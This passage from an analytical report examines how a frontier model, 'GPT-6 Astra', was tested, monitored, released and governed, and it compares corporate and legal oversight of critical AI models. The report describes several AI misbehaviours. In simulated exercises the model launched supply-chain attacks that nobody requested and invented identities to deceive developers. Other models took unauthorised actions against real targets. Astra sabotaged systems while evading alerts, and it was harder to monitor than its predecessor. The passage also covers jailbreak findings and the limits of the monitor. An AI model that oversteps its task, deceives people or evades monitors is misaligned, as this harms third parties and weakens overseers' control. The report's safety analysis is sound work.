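With a 10 per cent chance of a ban, the attacker succeeds about 4 per cent of the time if the layers fail independently, and about 30 per cent if they often fail together. An attacker with 20 accounts would have a 56 per cent chance even if the layers fail independently. Checking users' identities is therefore itself a safeguard, because it makes new accounts harder to get.

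OpenAI says that for biology it trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that they are less likely to share weaknesses. It also tests the layers together. Known cyber jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits on ExploitBench, but a search for new ones found several that got the model to help with exploit development. OpenAI then added protections against them. One part of this testing used about 200,000 hours on a standard AI chip, counting only the time spent running the model under attack. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost about $400,000, which a government or a large criminal group could afford.

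Four outside companies found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria, which is useful evidence, but OpenAI's own staff did find new ones, partly because they could read Astra's chain of thought and the internal rules. The UK's AI Security Institute had also published an automated method in February 2026 that produced widely usable jailbreaks against the best-defended systems of the time. OpenAI accepts that some such jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type. It aims to make them hard to find and to fix them quickly, so a release depends on the response team as much as on the model's refusal rate.

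### Attacks that nobody requested

Refusals don't help if the user asks for something permitted and the model chooses a harmful way to do it. AISI tested Astra for this by simulating difficult cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be available by accident. Another AI model simulated the internet's replies, so Astra couldn't reach any real system.

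Astra sometimes responded with a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker inserts malicious code into software that others rely on. It invented identities to deceive a project's developers and made useful contributions so that they would later accept harmful ones. The project was outside the exercise, and nobody had asked Astra to attack it.

Sources give two quite different rates for this behaviour. In OpenAI's system card of 3 September, AISI observed it in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The Next Web, citing AISI's post of 28 September, later reported that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

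The 12 and 29.2 per cent figures must be separate results. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the system card came out, so the later figure probably comes from new or revised scenarios, although a different definition of an attack could explain some of the gap. Averaging the two figures or treating either as the rate in ordinary use would be a mistake.

The comparison with Sol is more troubling than the exact rate. AISI concluded that Astra carried out this kind of attack more often than OpenAI's previous models, while OpenAI's decoy test found that Astra never took a forbidden shortcut and Sol often did. Both results can be true, since Astra may have learned to leave a test's own equipment alone but not other people's software. OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned is therefore well supported for some situations and doubtful for others.

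Astra often suspected that AISI's environment was a simulation, and it may have attacked only because it thought nobody would be hurt. That would make the result only slightly less worrying, because in earlier incidents models from other companies mistook parts of their surroundings for simulations and then acted against real targets.

AISI has also seen unrequested attacks outside simulations. In ten of 122 separate runs in the summer of 2026, it found 19 unauthorised actions, some aimed at real people and organisations. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run with GPT-5.6 Sol. None of these runs involved Astra, so they don't confirm its rate.

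The public version of Astra has protections that AISI switched off in its later test. OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that its normal production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. For Astra, it added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a task. The monitor runs alongside the model and doesn't approve each step in advance, so a harmful action can happen before it responds. For some requests from outside software, the monitor can send a warning but can't pause the conversation, because the system can't connect the separate requests.

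Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor. In one test, OpenAI's staff told it to sabotage a copy of the company's systems and hide what it was doing, and it sometimes succeeded without triggering the alert that calls the security team. A specialised monitor with a full view of the task caught almost every attempt. OpenAI released Astra because it considered the model's alignment the main protection and the monitor a second one. The company has said it will not accept a further loss of monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

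### Opening access in stages

OpenAI offered different users different access to Astra. General users got the model with its full cyber safeguards, while a small group of testers got access for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to extend this access to more defenders through Daybreak Blue, part of its programme for vetted security professionals. Individual members have to turn on stronger account security, and the company was taking steps to keep out high-risk organisations and countries.

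People can do much more with Daybreak Blue than with ordinary access. OpenAI tested Astra on writing proof-of-concept exploits, which are attacks that prove a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4 per cent of these tasks with ordinary access and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue. For authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences, completion rose from 7.4 to 76.9 per cent. Daybreak Blue members could also complete every task in a set on finding, analysing and repairing flaws.

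These figures show that vetting is both useful and dangerous. A defender needs to know which of 500 reported flaws an attacker could really use, and a working demonstration proves that a flaw is usable. But a criminal who takes over that defender's account gets the same help, so Daybreak Blue keeps monitoring its members and still blocks the riskiest requests.

A staged release also lets a developer find problems while few people have the model, but it detects some problems much better than others. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to someone planning a serious attack. A trial with 1,000 vetted testers would almost certainly include no such person, while a release to 50 million people would include about 500. A trial without misuse is therefore weak evidence about what malicious users would do with the model.

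The trial is more informative about the model's own mistakes, because those don't require a malicious user. Before the launch, OpenAI had Astra redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. Its monitor flagged 34 of the results, or 0.06 per cent, as serious misbehaviour, such as using a password without permission. At the same rate, a million tasks a day would produce about 630 such cases daily. OpenAI cautions that employees' tasks differ from customers', and none of this misbehaviour comes close to severe harm. Still, a small trial might miss a rare failure that would happen every day after a general release.

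### Mythos Preview's narrower release

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of cybersecurity partners because of the model's skill with zero-days. The partners could start looking for flaws while criminals had no access, unless someone stole the model or an account.

By early May, AISI had tested a rival model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found it about level with Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average scores on expert-level tasks of 71.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network in two of ten attempts. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5 without classifying it as Critical, a designation it first applied to Astra.

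The two companies made opposite decisions about models that scored similarly on AISI's tasks. Those tasks don't cover everything that worried Anthropic, and Mythos Preview may have been better at finding unknown flaws in real software. But the comparison suggests that a developer's policy can affect who gets access as much as the model's ability does. It also suggests that one company's limiting access may give defenders only a few weeks before a similar model is available elsewhere, though with its own safeguards.

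Anthropic's approach has a clear advantage if refusals are unreliable, because criminals can't jailbreak a model they can't reach. But the company has to decide in advance which defenders matter most, and many organisations with vulnerable software will not be on the list. OpenAI's approach reaches more of these organisations but also gives millions of strangers a chance to test the refusals.

### What a developer can take back

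In both releases, the weights stayed on servers that the developer or its partners control. If someone finds a serious jailbreak, OpenAI can block it for every user, switch off particular functions or withdraw the model.

A developer that publishes the weights loses these options and can no longer monitor use or ban users, and users can retrain the model to stop refusing. Developers can instead try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. AISI reported in October 2026 that this worked for openly published biological models, but that further training might undo the protection.

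Under its framework, OpenAI treats publishing a model's weights as a significant change in deployment, which can make an old Safeguards Report inapplicable. Testers are also supposed to consider retraining the model themselves, as an attacker could. Publishing Astra's weights would remove almost all the protection its safeguards provide, because most of them run outside the model. A decision that Astra is safe enough to offer through OpenAI's servers is therefore not a reason to publish its weights.

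A model may be hard to withdraw even if the developer keeps the weights private, because after months of use customers may depend on it so much that switching it off would also cause harm.

### Whether to give defenders a head start

The best argument for releasing a Critical model to defenders is that attackers will soon have a similar one. AISI compared the cyber abilities of leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models, and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

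If the same gap applied to Astra, an open-weight model with similar abilities would appear between January and April 2027. This is a rough guess, because AISI measured the gap before Astra existed. Astra was a large step up, so matching it may take longer. A later joint test by AISI and its US counterpart found that Kimi K3, another open-weight model, trailed the leading American closed models. But if a developer withheld Astra for a year, the same danger could easily arrive anyway through an open-weight model, and defenders would have lost time to prepare.

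A head start achieves less when fewer defenders get it, and very narrow access can waste most of it. Suppose a model can find 1,000 serious flaws, and attackers will get an equivalent model in five months. If defenders who use the model repair 20 per cent of the remaining flaws each month, about 330 are left by then. If so few defenders have access that they repair only 5 per cent a month, about 770 are left.

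Refusals can waste it as well. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company tried to analyse the attack with American frontier models, but their guardrails blocked the work. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The American models' safeguards had failed to distinguish a defender's work from an attacker's.

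The argument against release is that it can end the head start before defenders have used it. Vetted researchers need weeks to find a flaw, repair it and persuade people to install the repair. If attackers get the model on the same day as the researchers and find a reliable jailbreak, they can use the flaw in the meantime. OpenAI has to find every weakness in the safeguards or notice each one quickly, because attackers need only one.

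One of these arguments concerns access for defenders and the other mostly concerns access for everyone, so they conflict less than they seem to. A company can support defenders through a programme like Daybreak without putting the same model in a consumer app. General users of Astra can complete very few of the tasks that involve writing exploits, so the need for a head start is a weak reason for the general release. The case for that release depends on the ordinary work Astra does well and on the claim that its safeguards hold.

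That claim is plausible for casual misuse. It is less certain for a skilled group willing to work on the problem for months with many accounts, and that kind of group is also the most likely to use a Critical cyber model to cause a catastrophe. The published evidence supports early and fairly wide access for vetted defenders better than it supports general access on nearly the same day. OpenAI could have separated the two by several months and used the time to check whether jailbreaks that worked on earlier models continued to fail.

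### When a rival releases a similar model

OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its own safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must still avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and share information showing that its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. OpenAI justified releasing Astra by the strength of its safeguards and did not rely on this clause.

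The clause is based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other models already make possible. If criminals can download an equally capable model with no safeguards, OpenAI's refusals will mostly stop defenders and honest customers, so strict rules would bring little benefit.

The clause compares capability levels, but two models at the Critical level can differ greatly. Suppose 100 groups attempt a major attack, and two would succeed with a rival's unprotected model, while six would succeed with OpenAI's stronger model if it were also unprotected. If OpenAI removed its safeguards because the rival had none, the number of successful attacks could triple, even though both models had the same label. The condition on overall risk is supposed to prevent this, so staff would have to compare what the models can do.

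The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is meant to avoid what OpenAI calls a "race to the bottom on safety". It works tolerably well if the rival is another company with its own refusals and monitors, but it does very little if the rival has published its weights, because almost any safeguard is more protective than none. The clause is also most likely to apply to open-weight models, because they are the easiest case to confirm. Anyone can download and test one, while a closed rival's monitors are mostly hidden from OpenAI.

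A rival's release also affects only the case for safeguards against misuse. Criminals could use the rival's unprotected model instead, but that doesn't make Astra less likely to attack someone's software without being asked. OpenAI would therefore have no reason to relax its alignment standards or its monitoring of the model's own actions, however careless its competitors became.

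## Who can make a developer stop

OpenAI did not need any public authority's approval before it trained, used or sold GPT-6 Astra. A committee of its board can block a release. Outside the company, the European Commission comes closest to having that power, while the American state laws mostly require a developer to publish its own rules and follow them.

### Who can overrule whom at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot stop a model on its own. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members and chair, makes every final decision and can accept a risk that the group advised against. Management can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster" under the Preparedness Framework. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that decisions about moving a model to the next stage "may be reviewed" with the group, which suggests that the group does not review all of them.

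The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board ranks above management. Its powers became clearer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the terms on which the state's attorney general agreed not to object, including that the committee stays with the nonprofit and can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's risk thresholds.

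The Delaware commitments mention halting releases but not halting training. However, the committee oversees development and can require "mitigation measures", which could include a pause in training. For a Critical model, it would help to state the power to pause training explicitly, because the danger begins before release.

An agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) requires the corporation's directors to consider only its mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders, on safety and security issues. A director who voted to release a dangerous model because a delay would hurt the share price would break this rule, but an outsider would have trouble proving that motive.

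Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, welcomed this testimony but noted that the public doesn't know when or why the committee stepped in.

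But the group also found that in September 2026 Kolter was still the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the corporation's board. The agreements with the two states required a second such director by late October. The committee consists of part-time board members, and the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen had told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

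Two formal delays show that Weissman's word is too strong, but a committee can only stop what it has heard about. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to the cybersecurity test on 27 June 2026, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and advised that stopping the test "was not required". It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. In practice, the staff who handled the alert decided whether the test continued.

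Management also controls changes to the rules. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. For the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties, the company's lawyers run the process. OpenAI gives the Safety and Security Committee and the board of its Irish subsidiary major changes "for oversight", and promises to publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days. Neither process requires the consent of anyone outside the company. Under these rules, management could raise the Critical threshold a week before a model reached it, and only the nonprofit's board or committee could object in time.

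### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In 2023 OpenAI gave its Preparedness team the technical work behind the framework. The team ran evaluations, forecast risks and reported to the Safety Advisory Group. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and had divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this a day later, saying it had "not disbanded the Preparedness team".

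The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says these leaders all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety, and still considers them a team. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

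The arrangement matters more than its name because some dangers involve several subjects at once. For example, a model's hacking skill might let it escape the sandbox that staff use for a biology test, and the biology specialists might not know how good at hacking the model has become. Under the new arrangement, combining such findings seems to be mainly Jain's job. That can work, but it relies heavily on one manager who has many other responsibilities.

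### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient, and the board approved changes to the policy. The board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic. The trust can elect a majority of the board, but replacing directors is a slow way to stop a particular model.

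Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, internal councils at DeepMind and Google review the company's response when a model reaches a threshold. DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary public company, and has no nonprofit owner or trust that could overrule management on safety.

### What the laws do about a critical model

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but it does not forbid developing or releasing a critical model. A company that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a release earned a hypothetical $5 million a day, the company would earn back the maximum penalty for one violation in less than five hours. The penalty therefore works mainly through bad publicity and the prospect of a lawsuit by the state.

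A finding that a model is critical doesn't count as a "critical safety incident" under the California law. Incidents include injuries from a loss of control, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. The developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

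SB 53 also covers models that never go on sale. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Officials could therefore learn about a dangerous unreleased model, but possibly weeks after the developer did. The law gives them no power to order the developer to stop using the model.

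The law is also weaker when applied to OpenAI because the rule about halting development appears in its Preparedness Framework, not in the Frontier Governance Framework that the law requires. Not For Private Gain calls the legal document "watered-down", partly for this reason. The criticism is mostly fair, although OpenAI does say in the legal document that it may approve a model for continued development if the residual risk is acceptable. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI must therefore stop if the risk is unacceptable. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and it can change the document as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

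New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law dropped that ban and follows California's approach, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The European Union's AI Act does not ban critical models either, but it lets a public authority intervene. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information and access to a model, have independent experts evaluate it, and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15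 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, the maximum fine is about 11 days' revenue, a much stronger deterrent than California's penalty.

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice explains how companies can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but signatories promise to continue developing, using or selling a model only if they judge the systemic risk acceptable, so the code comes closest to a rule against developing a critical model. However, each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Commission can challenge a company's judgement, but its strongest powers concern models on the European market, and it would have much less power over a model that a company in California kept for its own staff.

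| Law or code | Forbids development? | Forbids release? | Requires reports? | Enforces the company's own rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Yes, on releases, internal use and safety incidents | Yes, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act as amended, from January 2027 | No | No | Yes, including incidents within 72 hours | Yes, with civil penalties |
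| EU AI Act | No | Not in advance, but the Commission can ask for a model's restriction or withdrawal and fine a company that refuses | Yes, on serious incidents | Not directly, since the duties come from the Act |
| Safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice | Only if the signatory judges the risk unacceptable | Only if the signatory judges the risk unacceptable | Yes, a report on each covered model | Yes, as a way of meeting the Act's duties |

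A critical-risk designation does not automatically lead to a stop in any of the four. Under the American laws, a company could face a penalty for breaking its own framework, and a vague framework is harder to break than a strict one. The laws could therefore discourage the precise promises that would be most useful to the public. The EU's approach is better in this respect because the duty to reduce systemic risk applies whatever the company has promised.

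The attorneys general of California and Delaware can hold OpenAI to the commitments it made when it restructured, which don't apply to other developers. If directors ignored safety to please investors, a state could take action over how they made the decision. But the agreements don't give the states the right to approve or reject a model.

### What companies have promised voluntarily

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. OpenAI already had a board committee when its agents attacked Hugging Face. An external auditor could add more,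 depending on who chooses the auditor and whether the public sees the findings.

RedState's *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026) reports that the administration had also set up a voluntary process for companies to submit powerful models for federal review before release. OpenAI said in August that it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test Astra's cyber abilities before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Such tests can change a company's decision, but the company can still release the model if the results are bad.

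Anthropic committed in September to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Transluce's six-week placement at OpenAI is an early example. Embedded evaluators can see internal tests and talk to the people who run them, so they are more likely than a visiting tester to notice something staff have overlooked. But they depend on the company for access, and a company that disliked their findings could decline to renew it. A public authority could reduce this problem by choosing the evaluators and receiving their reports directly.

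TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told a UK parliamentary committee in October 2026 what they would do if Britain's intelligence agencies or its AI Security Institute warned them about a model. Tom Duff Gordon, who leads OpenAI's policy work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said the company would investigate immediately and, if it controlled the model, could pause deployment or training, or decide not to release it. Lord Booth Smith, representing Anthropic, said his company would withdraw a model if one of the agencies presented convincing evidence that it was dangerous.

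Both men acknowledged that a developer may be unable to switch off copies of its models that other companies host on their own infrastructure. Their statements also leave each company to judge for itself whether the evidence is convincing. Anthropic said that it would withdraw a dangerous model, while OpenAI, in the remarks TVN24 quotes, said only that it could.

The technical means to stop a model are improving faster than the rules about who may use them. OpenAI's Control Room system can stop further output from a model in its research jobs within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家. Such a system would be of little use to the public if only the developer could decide to use it. US lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026).

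### Why developers might be the right people to decide

The strongest argument for leaving the decision to developers is speed, because no government agency could respond as quickly as they can to an event inside a private computer network. OpenAI reached its "cannot rule out" finding on Astra one evening in August and published it the next day. When a model in training reached the internet in September, the company's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

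But OpenAI's staff then took about two and a half hours to stop the run because they were unsure whether it should stop. The delay is a reason to write clearer rules, and an outside authority could help write them without handling the alerts itself. Other decisions leave more time for outside review. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical 25 days after it began to suspect that it was, and an outside body could have reviewed the evidence in that time.

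Developers also know more about their models. They have the weights, the training data and records of earlier failures, and they can test versions that outsiders never see. But they can still fail to run the right tests. Astra never took a forbidden shortcut in OpenAI's decoy test, but the AI Security Institute examined a situation that test did not cover and found that Astra sometimes launched supply-chain attacks nobody had requested.

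Companies sometimes stop without an order. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra although no law required it to, and says its tighter research security brought "great cost and delays". RedState presents the withheld release as proof that a company can turn down its own product. The decision is good evidence that self-regulation can work when the cost is bearable, as it was for OpenAI, which could keep selling GPT-6 Astra.

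### Why an outside authority might decide better

*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that private companies must not be the only ones to decide what is "safe enough", because everybody bears the risk. The paper compares AI with food and medicines, where manufacturers are not the sole judges of their own products. It calls for governments, universities and civil society to help set the thresholds as well as test the models, with safety margins to allow for uncertainty.

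Their argument is stronger for thresholds than for testing. The developer may well be the best judge of how a model performs on a hacking test, which is a technical matter, but engineers have no special claim to decide how much risk strangers should bear. At present OpenAI decides both, and its management can change those decisions.

The earlier decision rule shows how much the choice of judge could matter. With the figures used there, someone who counts all the losses from a disaster would restrict a model at about a 2 per cent probability of danger, while a company that expects to bear only a tenth of them would wait until about 17 per cent.

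Now suppose that a public authority counts all the losses but knows less, so that its estimates can be three times too high or too low. It would restrict models at true probabilities between about 0.7 and 6 per cent. Even at its worst, it would be closer to the right cut-off than the company with perfect knowledge. But if the company expected to pay for half of the losses, its cut-off would fall to about 4 per cent, and its better knowledge could make it the better judge. Stricter liability could therefore partly substitute for regulation, although no company could pay the full cost of a catastrophe.

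Public authorities have biases too. Officials take the blame if they approve a model that causes a disaster, but few people will blame them if defenders fail to repair a flaw because a model came out late, so they may be too cautious. Political pressure can also make them too lenient, as when a government fears that a rival country will take the lead.

### What nuclear power and aviation can teach

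In the United States, a company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to operate a reactor. The company does most of the safety analysis, since it knows the plant best, but the commission sets the standard and checks the work. The commission also keeps its own inspectors at the plants and can shut a plant down. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. It could do this before an accident happened and without the owner agreeing that the risk was unacceptable.

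Similarly, the Federal Aviation Administration must certify an airliner's design, and it accepts the risk of a catastrophic failure only if the chance is around one in a billion per flight hour. The agency certified the Boeing 737 MAX, but two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the agency's behalf, and the agency had not fully understood the system behind the crashes. An outside authority needs its own experts, or it may approve what the company tells it.

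The comparison with AI fails partly because AI developers lack the long failure records that reactor and aircraft engineers rely on. It also fails because hackers adapt to a system's defences, and a misaligned model might too, while reactor accidents do not.

A regulator would also find it difficult to act before a Critical model becomes dangerous, because the model may become dangerous during training. Nuclear regulators can inspect a reactor before it is fueled, while it is still harmless. To act that early, an AI regulator would have to license large training runs, including many that would turn out to be harmless. It would also have to work much faster than nuclear regulators, because OpenAI had already tested and withheld a successor to GPT-6 Astra within a month of the designation.

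A national regulator also has less power over AI than over a power station. It can lock a station's gates, but it cannot recall model weights that people abroad have copied, and it has no control over a foreign developer. RedState raises this objection about China. The objection weakens the case for stopping one country's companies over misuse, but not the case for stopping a model that attacks other people's systems during its own training.

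These differences make it hard to copy a numerical limit or a licence that takes years to obtain, but they don't justify leaving the final decision to the developer. Because a developer can act faster than a public authority, a law could require it to pause the riskiest work immediately, under its own procedures, when it finds that it "cannot rule out" critical capability. The developer would also have to notify the authority within a day of that finding. The authority could then bring in its own testers and decide whether the work may resume.
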